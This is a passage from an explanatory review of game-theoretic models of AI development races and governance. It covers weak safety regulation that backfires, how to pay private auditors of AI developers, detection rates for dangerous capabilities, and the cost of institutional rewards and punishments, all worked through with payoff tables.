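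Races with more than two developers raise a further difficulty, which the researchers leave to future work. If four out of five developers are willing to pledge and the fifth refuses, the four must either race unsafely or risk losing the prize to the fifth, so a single refusal could cancel everyone's pledge. The scheme also leaves openly unsafe developers unpunished however much they harm the public, because the comparison it relies on includes only what developers earn.

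### When weak rules lower safety

The race models mainly show the danger of sanctions that are too strong. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) warn that weak regulation can backfire, using a model without a race or imitation. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The first company chooses its investment knowing how the second will respond.

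In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

If the regulator requires the second company alone to reach 0.4, which is below what the two already achieve, the first company can stop investing because the second must meet the requirement by itself. The second company then adds the full 0.4, since it still makes a small profit.

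| | No regulation | Minimum of 0.4 for the second company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the first company | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the second company | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| First company earns | 0.1875 | 0.2 |
| Second company earns | 0.1875 | 0.04 |

Without the minimum standard, this tactic would have failed, because the second company would still have added only 0.25 and the first would have earned 0.125. The standard guarantees that someone else will make up most of the difference.

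In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies bargain over their shares, and a minimum safety level of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49. They prove that for any split that gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak minimum backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, because the product must then be at least as safe as before.

Rules for both companies can do much better. If the first has to reach 0.5 and the second has to bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both would have gained from investing more voluntarily, but neither could trust the other to do it. Regulation binds them both to invest more, much as punishment binds companies in the race to a safety pledge. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

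They also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules backfired when they required slightly less safety than the companies provided without regulation and applied mostly to the second company. Rules that applied about equally to both companies could raise both companies' earnings.

These results don't apply directly to the race model. Laufer and colleagues assume that safer products bring in more revenue, whereas precautions in the race only add expense and delay. In the race with an institution, a weak cut in speed never makes unsafe development more common. The harm comes from slowing developers that stay unsafe, as in the fall from 31 to 23 a round. The race model also treats each developer as a single firm that controls its whole product, so it can't be used to study what happens when one company leaves safety to another.

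The two models also have different implications for how strict a regulator should be. Laufer and colleagues' results favour a standard stricter than current practice, while in the race model a stronger sanction is more likely to suppress risks worth taking.

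## Paying auditors to catch unsafe developers

Governments may lack the expertise to inspect AI developers themselves. They could instead license private auditors and require every developer to use one, but they would have to pay the auditors in a way that rewards careful work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem by adding a population of auditors to the race model. It builds on Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets", in which governments set safety targets and private regulators compete to check that companies meet them. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) keeps the model and tests it under more conditions.

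The model has 50 developers and 50 auditors, and each auditor chooses to be high or low quality. A high-quality auditor pays for better tools and staff and catches an unsafe developer with probability p_h. A low-quality auditor catches one with probability p_l, which is zero in the main version. Without government payments, a high-quality auditor makes a net profit of r_h = −1 on each developer it audits and a low-quality one makes r_l = 0, so auditors choose low quality.

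Developers can see an auditor's quality before they decide how to behave, but the government can't. This allows a third strategy besides AS and AU, called VS, in which developers play SAFE when their auditor is high-quality and UNSAFE when it is not.

An unsafe developer that gets caught has to slow down to a fraction φ of the safe speed. At φ = 0.5, it moves half as fast as a safe rival. It would then certainly lose in the other race models, but here it still has a φ/(1 + φ) chance of winning, or one in three.

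The per-round payoffs below use p_r = 0.6, p_h = 0.6, φ = 0.5, s = 1.5 and B/W = 100, and leave out market income.

| | Low-quality auditor, rival plays AS | Low-quality auditor, rival plays AU | High-quality auditor, rival plays AS | High-quality auditor, rival plays AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| AU earns | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

Under a good auditor, an unsafe developer earns an average of 44 a round against a safe rival. It escapes the auditor 40 per cent of the time, and then has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and collecting 150 a round, which contributes 24. The other 60 per cent of the time it gets caught and has a one in three chance of a prize worth 100 a round, which contributes 20. Against either kind of rival, safe development earns more than unsafe development under a good auditor and less under a poor one.

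The paper has two misprints that could confuse anyone who checks these figures against it. Its payoff table omits the factor s from what an uncaught unsafe developer wins against a safe one, but without that factor the model doesn't reproduce the usual threshold when nobody is monitoring. Both versions of the paper also reverse the inequalities that define the zones. They give safety as risk-dominant when p > 1/(3s) and better for the group when p > 1/s, where p = 1 − p_r is the chance of escaping disaster. The correct conditions are p < 1/(3s) and p < 1/s, which give the familiar thresholds of 1 − 1/(3s) and 1 − 1/s for p_r.

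### Bounties and vigilant payments

Paying every auditor the same amount would change nothing, because low-quality auditing would still earn 1 more than high-quality auditing. The payment has to depend on something the government can observe, and Bova and his co-authors compare two options.

Under a bounty, the government pays an auditor g for catching an unsafe developer and nothing otherwise. (The journal version calls this an "Adversarial Incentive".) Under a vigilant payment, every auditor receives g, but the government takes it back on discovering that the auditor let an unsafe developer through. The auditor's earnings, with values for g = 1.2, are:

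| Developers play | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | r_h = −1 | r_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g = 1.2 |
| AU | r_h + g·p_h = −0.28 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g·p_h² = −0.57 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |
| VS | r_h = −1 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |

The squares fit a race in which both developers are unsafe and the auditor must catch both to keep its money.

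The bottom row shows that a bounty fails, even though the government pays only for results. When a good auditor arrives, VS developers become safe, so the auditor spends 1 and has nobody to catch. If poor auditors occasionally catch someone, the bounty makes matters worse, because developers behave unsafely in front of poor auditors and only poor auditors collect it.

With a vigilant payment, a good auditor that deters everyone keeps the full g. A poor auditor facing VS developers keeps it only if it happens to catch them. High quality is the better choice when

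r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²,

or

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

With the model's values, the payment g must exceed 1, the extra cost of a good audit. If poor auditors caught half of unsafe developers (p_l = 0.5), g would have to exceed 1.33. A payment of 1.2 stops working once p_l is above about 0.41, but at that point poor audits already catch many unsafe developers.

The argument against bounties depends on developers recognising a good auditor in advance. If they couldn't, some would misjudge their auditor and get caught, and a large enough bounty would pay for some careful work. The assumption that developers can judge an auditor's quality but the government can't is also a little odd. A company being audited does learn how thorough the audit is, but it may already have made many of its safety choices by then.

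### What happens when both populations learn

In the simulations, auditors copy higher-earning auditors, and developers copy higher-earning developers. At p_r = 0.6 and s = 1.5, in the middle of the dilemma zone, Bova and colleagues find that no auditors invest in quality under a bounty and developers remain unsafe. Under a vigilant payment of the same size, the most common outcome is good auditors paired with VS developers, who behave safely because the auditors are good.

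Solving the model with these values gives a rough idea of the shares. The calculation uses β = 0.02 for developers and β = 3.5 for auditors, who earn much less and so need a larger β to respond as readily to differences in pay.

| Auditors | Developers | Share of time, bounty | Share of time, vigilant payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| high quality | VS (behaving safely) | 0% | 61% |
| high quality | AS | 0% | 1% |
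| low quality | AS | 0% | 3% |
| low quality | VS (behaving unsafely) | 50% | 2% |
| low quality | AU | 50% | 32% |

Vigilant payments cut unsafe development from nearly all of the time to about 35 per cent. The remaining unsafe development comes from drift, like the drift that removes punishers from a safe population. Under good auditors, VS and AS developers behave identically, so AS can replace VS by chance. Auditors then receive g whether they work or not, so they stop investing. Without effective audits, AU or VS developers soon displace the AS ones. If VS developers take over, good auditors become profitable again and safety returns quickly. If AU developers take over, a good auditor would earn −0.57, so safety cannot return until VS replaces AU by chance.

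With a bounty of 1.2, a good auditor would lose money even if every developer were unsafe. Raising the bounty to 3 fixes this, but developers in the same calculation are still unsafe about 95 per cent of the time. Good auditors now enter an unsafe market, but they leave as soon as they have made it safe. The population then gets stuck with poor auditors and VS developers, and a good auditor again finds nobody to catch.

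The journal version also tests splitting the money between vigilant payments and bounties. The system collapses if a fifth goes to bounties but weakens only slightly if a tenth does. The payoff table suggests this happens because bounties reduce the vigilant payment, not because they are harmful in themselves. Spending a fifth of the 1.2 budget on bounties leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, just below the required 1, while spending a tenth leaves 1.08. A government with a larger budget could probably afford some bounties as well.

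Bova et al. find that vigilant payments are less effective with about 10 developers than with 50. Chance has more influence on which strategy spreads in a small population, so developers respond less reliably to good audits. Reducing the number of auditors to 10 makes no difference. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI systems, so the result for 10 developers may be more relevant to them.

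### How many unsafe developers an auditor should catch

Catching more unsafe developers can lead to over-regulation in this model. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 brings developers' behaviour closest to what is best for them collectively.

The payoffs show where this number comes from. Leaving out the cost of precautions, and with φ = 0.5, safe developers are risk-dominant under a good auditor when

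p_r > 1 − K/s, where K = (3 − p_h)(1 + p_h) / (3(3 + p_h)(1 − p_h)).

If the auditor catches nobody, K is 1/3 and the threshold is the usual 1 − 1/(3s). Safety is better for the group when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, so the two thresholds are equal when K = 1, which happens at p_h = √7 − 2, or about 0.65.

| Detection rate p_h | Safety risk-dominant when p_r exceeds, s = 1.5 | Safety risk-dominant when p_r exceeds, s = 3 |
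|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.42 |
| *Safety better for the group* | *0.33* | *0.67* |

The best detection rate is the same for every speed advantage s. Auditors can also produce the right threshold at s = 1.5, which an institution could not do by cutting speed by a fixed amount. An auditor that catches some developers and misses others changes how often the unsafe developer wins, so it can move the threshold gradually.

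A harsher penalty needs less detection. The same calculation gives these pairs:

| What happens to a caught developer | φ | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| It has to stop | 0 | 0.45 |
| It moves at half the safe speed | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| It moves at the safe speed | 1 | 0.83 |

Bova and colleagues prefer the middle option, which makes an unsafe developer go back and meet past and present safety requirements. This would slow the developer down without removing it from the market, and it seems more realistic to them than the alternatives. They doubt that auditors will reach very high detection rates for new technology, which is a reason against leniency. They also doubt that a government could shut a powerful company out of its market, and point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust action.

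The exact figure of 0.65 isn't a reliable target for real audits, because it depends on φ, on the assumed one in three chance of catching up, and on counting only developers' payoffs per round. But detection and penalties can still substitute for each other in real audits, so how good an audit needs to be depends on what happens to a developer that fails it.

### How much to pay, and whether the government should do it instead

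To choose the payment g, the researchers average the developers' welfare over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and over all disaster risks, treating every combination as equally likely. Welfare rises sharply once g passes 1, because good auditors can then survive among VS developers. Somewhat larger payments attract more good auditors, but very large ones lower welfare.

A large payment keeps good auditors in business even when they deter nobody. According to the payoff table, a good auditor facing always-unsafe (AU) developers does better than a poor one when g·p_h² exceeds 1, which at p_h = 0.6 means g above about 2.8. The journal version's appendix reports this switch at g = 2, which doesn't fit its own table. In the innovation zone, such auditors over-regulate. For instance, at p_r = 0.1 and s = 3, two unsafe developers with a poor auditor each earn 135 a round. A good auditor reduces this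 to about 92 without making them safe.

Bova and his co-authors also consider a government inspectorate that always works at high quality. They give it the same detection rate of 0.6 and find that it removes all unsafe development from the dilemma zone, which the auditors don't manage. (By the payoff table, a narrow strip of unsafe development should survive, from 0.33 to 0.41 at s = 1.5.) But it also slows developers throughout the innovation zone, and the resulting loss is so large that the researchers favour private auditors when the risk is unknown.

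Private auditors do better in this comparison because they lose their payments and stop investing where developers stay unsafe despite good audits. Developers there are then left alone without anyone having to measure the risk. The researchers describe this as a failsafe. It is an unusual argument for a safety institution because it relies on auditors withdrawing from the markets where developers misbehave most persistently.

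The comparison also puts the government at an unnecessary disadvantage. Private auditors adjust their effort when it is unprofitable, but the inspectorate never learns and can't reduce its effort. A government that reviewed its inspections after a few years could make some of the same adjustments. The comparison also depends on the range of cases it covers. With s spread evenly from 1 to 5, about 60 per cent of all combinations fall in the innovation zone and only about 27 per cent in the dilemma zone. If dangerous races are more likely than that, the inspectorate's advantage deserves more weight.

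Vigilant payments work only if the government discovers the unsafe developers that auditors miss, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only a fraction q of them, a poor auditor facing VS developers keeps its payment the rest of the time, and g has to exceed 1/q instead of 1. If the government learned of a miss only when a disaster followed, then at p_r = 0.6 the payment would have to exceed about 1.7, more than the 1.2 used in the simulations. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs strong monitoring of its own, and describe private auditors as a complement to public regulation.

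### Shared disasters and harm to outsiders

In the model described so far, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. In reality, one company's disaster might bring down the whole industry, for example by provoking a political backlash. Adding this possibility to the model enlarges the dilemma zone, because a developer can lose everything through a rival's carelessness as well as its own.

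Suppose, for example, that two unsafe developers each cause a disaster with probability p_r and that either disaster ruins both. Each then keeps its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)² instead of 1 − p_r. At s = 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a p_r of about 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. It grows mostly by taking over part of the innovation zone, so audits do harm in fewer cases. The researchers also find that developers are easier to deter under shared risk, and private auditors become much more likely to improve welfare overall.

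Harm to people outside the industry changes only how we assess the outcome. Developers don't bear this harm, so they and the auditors behave exactly as before. Bova and colleagues consider harm equal to 20 per cent of the benefit society gets from having new AI capabilities as soon as possible. Private auditors then look significantly better, and when the harm is large enough, over-regulation stops being an important concern. Larger payments and higher detection rates become justified.

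How far the balance shifts depends on how the harm is counted. One simple way is to add a cost H to outsiders, per developer and round, whenever unsafe development ends in disaster. With s = 1.5 and B/W = 100, everyone being safe is better when

50 > 75 × (1 − p_r) − H × p_r,

or

p_r > 25/(75 + H).

| Harm to outsiders H | As a share of what an unsafe developer earns without disaster | Safety is better when p_r exceeds |
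|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 75 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 675 | 900% | 0.03 |

When harm is counted this way, a harm of 20 per cent makes a modest difference, but a disaster whose harm to the public is many times what the developers stood to gain almost eliminates the innovation zone. Many of the AI disasters people worry about would be that severe.

An example in the paper shows how much the result depends on whether harm to outsiders is counted. Purely as an illustration, the researchers suppose that large language models carry a disaster risk of around 50 per cent, through misinformation, and that skipping precautions makes development about four times as fast. At that speed (s = 4), the dilemma zone starts at a risk of 0.75, so most of the likely cases fall in the innovation zone and audits would mainly over-regulate. An even chance of disaster is worth taking in the model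 because two unsafe developers would earn 100 a round each on average, against 50 for two safe ones. Safe development would be better if each disaster also did outsiders more than 100 of harm a round per developer, which is half of what an unsafe developer earns when all goes well.

Bova and colleagues suggest that auditors could enforce safety pledges between developers, since better detection makes it riskier to break one. But these pledges don't account for harm to outsiders, so where that harm is large, they can't replace government targets that apply to everyone.

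### Can the auditors be trusted?

The simulations do not include dishonest auditors. Under a bounty, auditors would be tempted to invent or exaggerate violations, particularly when developers are behaving well and there are few real violations to report. The researchers add that bounties would set auditors against companies, although many advocates of AI safety work inside those companies. They warn that a reputation system could have the same effect as a bounty if it gave the auditors who reported the most violations the highest ratings, and so the most future work.

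Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their software, work well. Bova et al. argue that they don't have the same problem as bounties for auditors because the company offers the reward itself and usually loses no more than the cost of a repair, so it has no reason to avoid skilled investigators. If regulators started punishing companies for what bug hunters found, bug bounties could run into that problem too.

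Vigilant payments create the opposite temptation, since an auditor that finds nothing keeps its money as long as nobody else finds anything either. A developer could also pay its auditor to look away, and the prize for winning a race may be far larger than anything a government would offer. The researchers acknowledge that captured auditors could be worse than none, because they would give a false impression of safety. They don't model this, but they argue that a company would find it hard to collude with most of a large number of auditors, especially with the government watching as well. This is reasonable if the government assigns auditors or several check the same system, but a company that chooses its own auditor needs to find only one willing to cooperate.

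So who hires the auditor may matter as much as how the government pays it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under current US proposals for private oversight of AI, developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that the insurers assessing the risk would have their own money at stake. In the race model, fees from developers would change the gap between r_l and r_h. If developers paid lenient auditors 1 more than strict ones, the gap would double and the vigilant payment would have to exceed 2.

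In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The reported terms don't specify who would pay. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for finishing the audits.

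Auditors need oversight too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord behind these pledges doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the same gap exists in the model, where the government can judge auditors only by what they miss. The journal version also tests a penalty for auditors whose negligence contributes to a disaster. A high enough penalty eliminates low-quality auditing at all but the lowest risks. It could also drive good auditors out of the market if they risked penalties for disasters they couldn't realistically prevent.

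Nobody knows what detection rate real auditors would achieve. The researchers suggest estimating it from the reliability of existing audits in related sectors. They expect it to be hard to measure later, because successful audits leave few incidents to learn from. Regulators might then judge auditors by how well they spot minor violations, which helps only if the same methods also reveal serious ones. The government could soften the penalties if detection turned out to be too high, but paying auditors more might not help if it were far too low, because adequate tests might not exist yet.

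The detection rate may also change during a race. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model tests that look for increasingly dangerous abilities in an AI system. The most dangerous ability that the tests reveal is only a lower limit on what the system can do. If the system's true level of danger is y_t, the probability that the tests reveal a level of at least y* is

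1 − e^(−R),

where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between y* and y_t. Suppose the tests have a sensitivity of 1 per unit of danger. A system half a unit past a danger threshold then has a 39 per cent chance of being recognised as past it, and a system two units past has an 86 per cent chance. If nobody has built tests for the levels just above the threshold, R stays at zero there and the tests miss the crossing entirely.

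A fixed p_h of 0.6 therefore assumes that auditors keep improving their tests as fast as developers improve their systems. The 2024 paper identifies competition between leading AI companies as one reason auditors may not keep up. Competition can prevent testing resources from building up, or stop companies and governments from acting on good results. The auditing model includes the cost of better tests only as a constant gap of 1 between r_l and r_h. If that cost rises as AI systems become more capable, a payment that was large enough at the start of a race could become too small before the race ends.

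## What rewards and punishments cost an institution

The race model with an institution leaves out the cost of punishing developers. Researchers have studied this cost mainly in simpler games, in which each person either cooperates or defects and an outside body pays to encourage cooperation. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) show how to calculate the cost in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*.

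Suppose that j people in a population of N cooperate. The institution can raise each cooperator's payoff by θ, which costs it θ/a per person, or lower each defector's payoff by θ, which costs θ/b. The numbers a and b measure how efficient rewards and punishments are (this b has nothing to do with the market income in the race). A mixed scheme uses whichever is cheaper at the time. With N = 100 and a = b = 1, one time step costs:

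| Scheme | Cost | 10 cooperators | 90 cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | jθ/a | 10θ | 90θ |
| Punishment | (N − j)θ/b | 90θ | 10θ |
| Mixed | the smaller of the two | 10θ | 10θ |

Imitation depends only on the gap between the two payoffs, and a reward and a punishment of the same size close that gap equally. The institution can therefore choose between them on cost alone. The costs are equal when j = aN/(a + b), where j is the number of cooperators, N is the population size, and a and b are the efficiencies of reward and punishment. If the two are equally efficient, the institution should switch from reward to punishment when half the population cooperates. If punishment is three times as efficient, it should switch at 25 per cent.

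### How the total depends on the size of the incentive

To keep the population cooperative for at least a share ω of the time in the long run, θ has to be at least

ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − Δ,

where Δ is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's, averaged over every possible mix. The race payoffs give a sense of scale. At p_r = 0.6, safe developers earn about 20.5 a round less than unsafe ones on this average. To keep 100 developers safe 99 per cent of the time, an institution would have to pay each safe one, or fine each unsafe one, about 25 a round at β = 0.01 and about 21 at β = 0.1. (Duong and colleagues write that the required incentive rises with β when the target is above one half, but their formula shows that it falls.)

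The total cost covers the time steps in which the population is mixed, between one uniform state and the next. It is the sum, over each j from 1 to N − 1, of the expected number of time steps with j cooperators multiplied by the cost of one such step. This sum has no simple formula in general, but Duong and colleagues work out two extreme cases.

When selection is so weak that payoffs hardly matter, reward and punishment cost the same in every game they study:

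N²θ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

or about 52,000θ for 100 people. When selection is very strong, the cost in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on whether the incentive is large enough to make cooperation pay. For N = 100 and a = b = 1:

| Incentive | Reward | Punishment | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| too small at every mix | N²θ/(N − 1) ≈ 101θ | N²θ = 10,000θ | 101θ |
| large enough at every mix | N²θ = 10,000θ | N²θ/(N − 1) ≈ 101θ | 101θ |

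The figure of 101 is about how many steps a lone defector among 99 cooperators lasts before switching back, since only one person reconsiders in each step. During those steps the institution either rewards the 99 cooperators or punishes the one defector, so punishment is 99 times cheaper for protecting cooperation that already exists. When the incentive is too small to work, reward is 99 times cheaper, but only because hardly anyone earns it.

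The most expensive incentive can lie between these two cases. If θ exactly cancels the defectors' advantage, neither strategy is favored and the population drifts for a long time. Reward and punishment then each cost about 52,000θ, regardless of the strength of selection. An institution that lowers θ to save money can therefore spend more in total.

This helps to explain Duong and colleagues' numerical results for a Prisoner's Dilemma with 10 players. When β is low, the total cost rises steadily with θ. When β is high, it rises, drops sharply and then rises again. Cooperators in this game earn 1.3 less than defectors when only one person cooperates and 2.2 less when nine do. An incentive of 1.8 therefore makes cooperation more profitable than defection while cooperators are rare but not once they are common, so the population stays mixed for a long time and the institution keeps paying. Above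 2.2, cooperation takes over quickly, and further increases in θ only raise the total cost.

Costs follow different patterns in other games. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, costs rise to a peak, drop sharply and then level off. In the Hawk and Dove game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, the cost of rewards only rises. In a collective-risk game, a common model of climate policy, members of a group that makes too few contributions may lose everything they have left. The rise and fall in cost at high β is more pronounced there when the loss is more likely.

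All these totals exclude the time when everybody behaves alike, which is nearly all the time if people rarely experiment. In a fully cooperative population of 100, an institution that rewards cooperation spends 100θ in every step, while one that punishes defection spends nothing. At 25 a round, rewards for 100 safe developers would come to 2,500 a round, about half of what those developers earn from the race. Over a long period, rewards therefore cost much more than 99 times as much as punishments.

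### Rewarding first and punishing later

Punishment has no such advantage in establishing cooperation. Under strong selection and with the same waiting times, converting 99 defectors costs about 52,000θ with either incentive, because rewards cost little at the start and a lot at the end, while the reverse is true of punishments. The mixed scheme costs about 14,000θ.

In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) arrive at the same policy for an institution with a fixed budget. In each group of a public goods game, the institution splits its budget equally among the cooperators it rewards or the defectors it punishes, so the effect on each person is larger when it targets fewer people. With a budget of 5 and one cooperator in a group of five, it could give the cooperator 5 or take 1.25 from each of the four defectors.

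They prove that the best policy is to spend the whole budget on rewards until cooperation reaches a threshold, then spend it all on punishment. The threshold is 50 per cent if rewards and punishment are equally efficient, and lower if punishment is more efficient. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget or the return on contributions, which makes the rule easy to apply.

In groups of five whose pot doubles, a member gains 0.6 by keeping a contribution of 1. Reward alone or punishment alone needs a budget of 0.6 per person to bring about full cooperation from any starting point. By the paper's formulas, the switching policy needs about half that, 0.31. Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a grid. With a budget of 0.22 per person, the switching policy produced full cooperation, but rewards alone left cooperators scattered among defectors. Restoring cooperation after a single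 defection cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with punishment.

In a race at p_r = 0.6, a lone safe developer earns about 30.5 less per round than each of the 99 unsafe developers. Closing that gap with a reward would cost about 30.5 per round, because only one developer would receive it. Fining the 99 unsafe developers instead would have the same effect on imitation but cost about 3,000 per round at the same efficiency. A government might therefore subsidise the first few companies to adopt expensive precautions, and penalise the rest only once most of the industry had followed.

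Chen and colleagues point out that participants in experiments who can use both incentives also tend to start with rewards and move on to punishment, but they switch when contributions are falling, which is when rewards work best in the model. The researchers leave open whether participants are making a mistake or reacting to something the model lacks.

### Spending and welfare

An incentive that is cheap for the institution may still be expensive for society. Suppose 90 of 100 people cooperate and a = b = 1. Rewards cost the institution 90θ, but the cooperators gain 90θ, so nothing is lost overall. Punishment costs it only 10θ, but the defectors lose another 10θ, which makes society 20θ worse off. (This assumes that raising the money costs nothing.)

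Han, Duong and Perc (2024) find in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* that institutional rewards leave society better off under a much wider range of conditions than punishments that achieve similar cooperation. Moderate incentives often do better than the strongest ones.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, show that the cheapest incentive often isn't the one with the highest welfare. Part of this difference arises because they again count only mixed populations. When a reward is a straight transfer, the incentive's strength, θ, doesn't affect welfare at any given mix. Their total welfare still falls once θ is large, because a strong incentive moves the population out of the mixed states sooner and leaves fewer steps to count.

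An institution could also pay other people to punish and reward. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models a population of cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders. Paying the punishers and rewarders substantially raises cooperation and welfare, while paying ordinary cooperators achieves little.

In the race, a subsidy of 10 a round for punishers would give them the same advantage over always-safe developers as the fine of 10 in the earlier example, which cut unsafe development from 99 to about 4 per cent. The subsidy would also help punishers against unsafe developers. But it would cost 1,000 a round if every developer were a punisher, even though there would be nobody to punish. As with the fine, the institution would also need to know who was really prepared to punish.

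### Paying people to join an agreement or to keep it

A voluntary agreement needs people to join and then comply, and an institution can spend money encouraging either. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) studies how to divide the money between the two. In its model, two firms each choose between a more and a less profitable technology, and they compete for the same customers if they choose the same one. Before choosing, they can agree to take different technologies and have the firm with the more profitable one compensate the other.

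The institution has a budget of u per firm. It pays a share γ of this to every firm willing to join. It uses the rest either to reward firms that keep the agreement or to punish firms that break it. The researchers compare two versions of the game:

| Firms' choices | Game 1: earnings | Game 2: earnings |
|---|---|---|
| both choose the more profitable technology | 2 each | 0.5 each |
| one chooses each | 5 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
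| both choose the less profitable technology | 0 each | 0 each |

With u = 1 in Game 2, rewards keep coordination close to its maximum until about 90 per cent of the budget goes to paying firms to join. Punishment works best when that share is about 60 per cent, and much less well when it is higher or lower. This makes sense because a firm can escape punishment by never joining, so an institution that relies on punishment has to pay firms to join.

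In Game 1, coordination stays low however the institution divides a budget of 1. Under rewards, it falls steadily towards zero as more of the budget is spent on getting firms to join the agreement. A firm in this game earns more from the better technology whatever its rival does, so it always has a reason to break the agreement, and spending on joining doesn't change that. The payoffs therefore seem unfavourable to coordination, although Ogbo and colleagues describe the game as favourable to it.

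The paper concludes that rewards consistently beat punishments, but its results are more mixed. In Game 2, rewards raise the frequency of coordination by up to 0.31 more than punishments do, but punishments do better by up to 0.11 at some other budgets and divisions. In Game 1, punishments usually do slightly better. The comparison gives both schemes the same budget per firm, but the institution can spend different amounts under each. If every firm complies, it pays out the whole reward budget but none of the punishment budget.

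Safety pledges in the AI race also need developers to join, but paying them to do so would spoil the scheme's main advantage, that pledges spread only where safety benefits developers as a group. Suppose an institution pays g a round to every developer that offers to pledge. With s = 1.5, developers that offer and keep their word are then risk-dominant over openly unsafe ones when

51 + 2g > 77 × (1 − p_r).

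Without a payment, pledges prevail only if the level of risk, p_r, exceeds about 0.34. A payment of 5 lowers this threshold to about 0.21, so pledges spread into part of the innovation zone and over-regulation returns. With a payment of about 13, pledges prevail at any level of risk. Spending money on checking that developers keep their pledges doesn't have this effect.

### Thresholds in a model of AI-generated misinformation

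*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies rewards and punishments directly to AI companies, though not in a race. Companies choose whether to produce true or false information, users choose whether to rely on it, and regulators choose whether to regulate. Each group gradually shifts towards the choice with the higher payoff.

Truthful information costs a company C₁ to produce and earns it R₁ if users rely on it. If users rely on false information, the company loses L₁ in reputation. A regulator gives truthful companies a reward F and fines the others αF. When regulators are active and users rely on the information, truth pays if

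F(1 + α) + R₁ + L₁ > C₁.

If users have stopped relying on AI companies, R₁ and L₁ disappear and the condition becomes F(1 + α) > C₁, which is harder to meet. Truth, use and regulation can last together only if two further conditions hold. Users must gain more from true information than it costs them to use it, counting what they would miss by ignoring it. Regulators must gain more from regulation than it costs them to administer it.

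In one set of simulations, C₁ is 10, R₁ and L₁ are 3 each and F is 2. True information can then last if α is above 1, but it can bring back users who have left only if α is above 4. Between those values, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Li and colleagues ran the model from 64 starting points. Companies always ended up producing false information when α was 1 and true information when α was 10.

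They conclude that neither punishment nor market incentives alone can suppress misinformation and that regulators should combine rewards with fines. Their condition doesn't support this, because only the sum of the reward and the fine matters to a company. A fine above 10 would be enough to suppress misinformation without any reward or users.

A better argument for fines is that rewards cost money. The model includes administrative costs in the regulator's payoff but not the rewards it pays out. With the numbers above, the regulator gains 3 by regulating when companies are truthful and users rely on them. Rewards without fines would have to exceed 4 to keep companies truthful, so a regulator that paid for them itself would do better not to regulate. A fine of the same size would avoid that expense.

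### What carries over to the AI race

The race between always-safe and always-unsafe developers is a game with two strategies, so the results for such games apply if an institution pays or fines developers. The type of game depends on the disaster risk, p_r. With s = 1.5, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when p_r is between about 0.34 and 0.67. Above 0.67 it is a Stag Hunt, because a developer facing a safe rival then does better by being safe too. The advice to reward early and punish later should hold in both games, since it follows from how many developers of each kind there are.

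The formulas don't fit an institution that slows developers down, because in them each extra unit of θ changes payoffs by the same amount, while a cut in speed matters mainly when it changes who wins. If larger cuts cost the institution more, the cheapest cut that reliably protects safe developers at s = 1.5 is therefore barely above 0.5, and a regulator would have to know s quite precisely to find it. Nobody has estimated what it costs to slow a company by a given amount, and the expense may be mostly legal work that hardly depends on the size of the cut.

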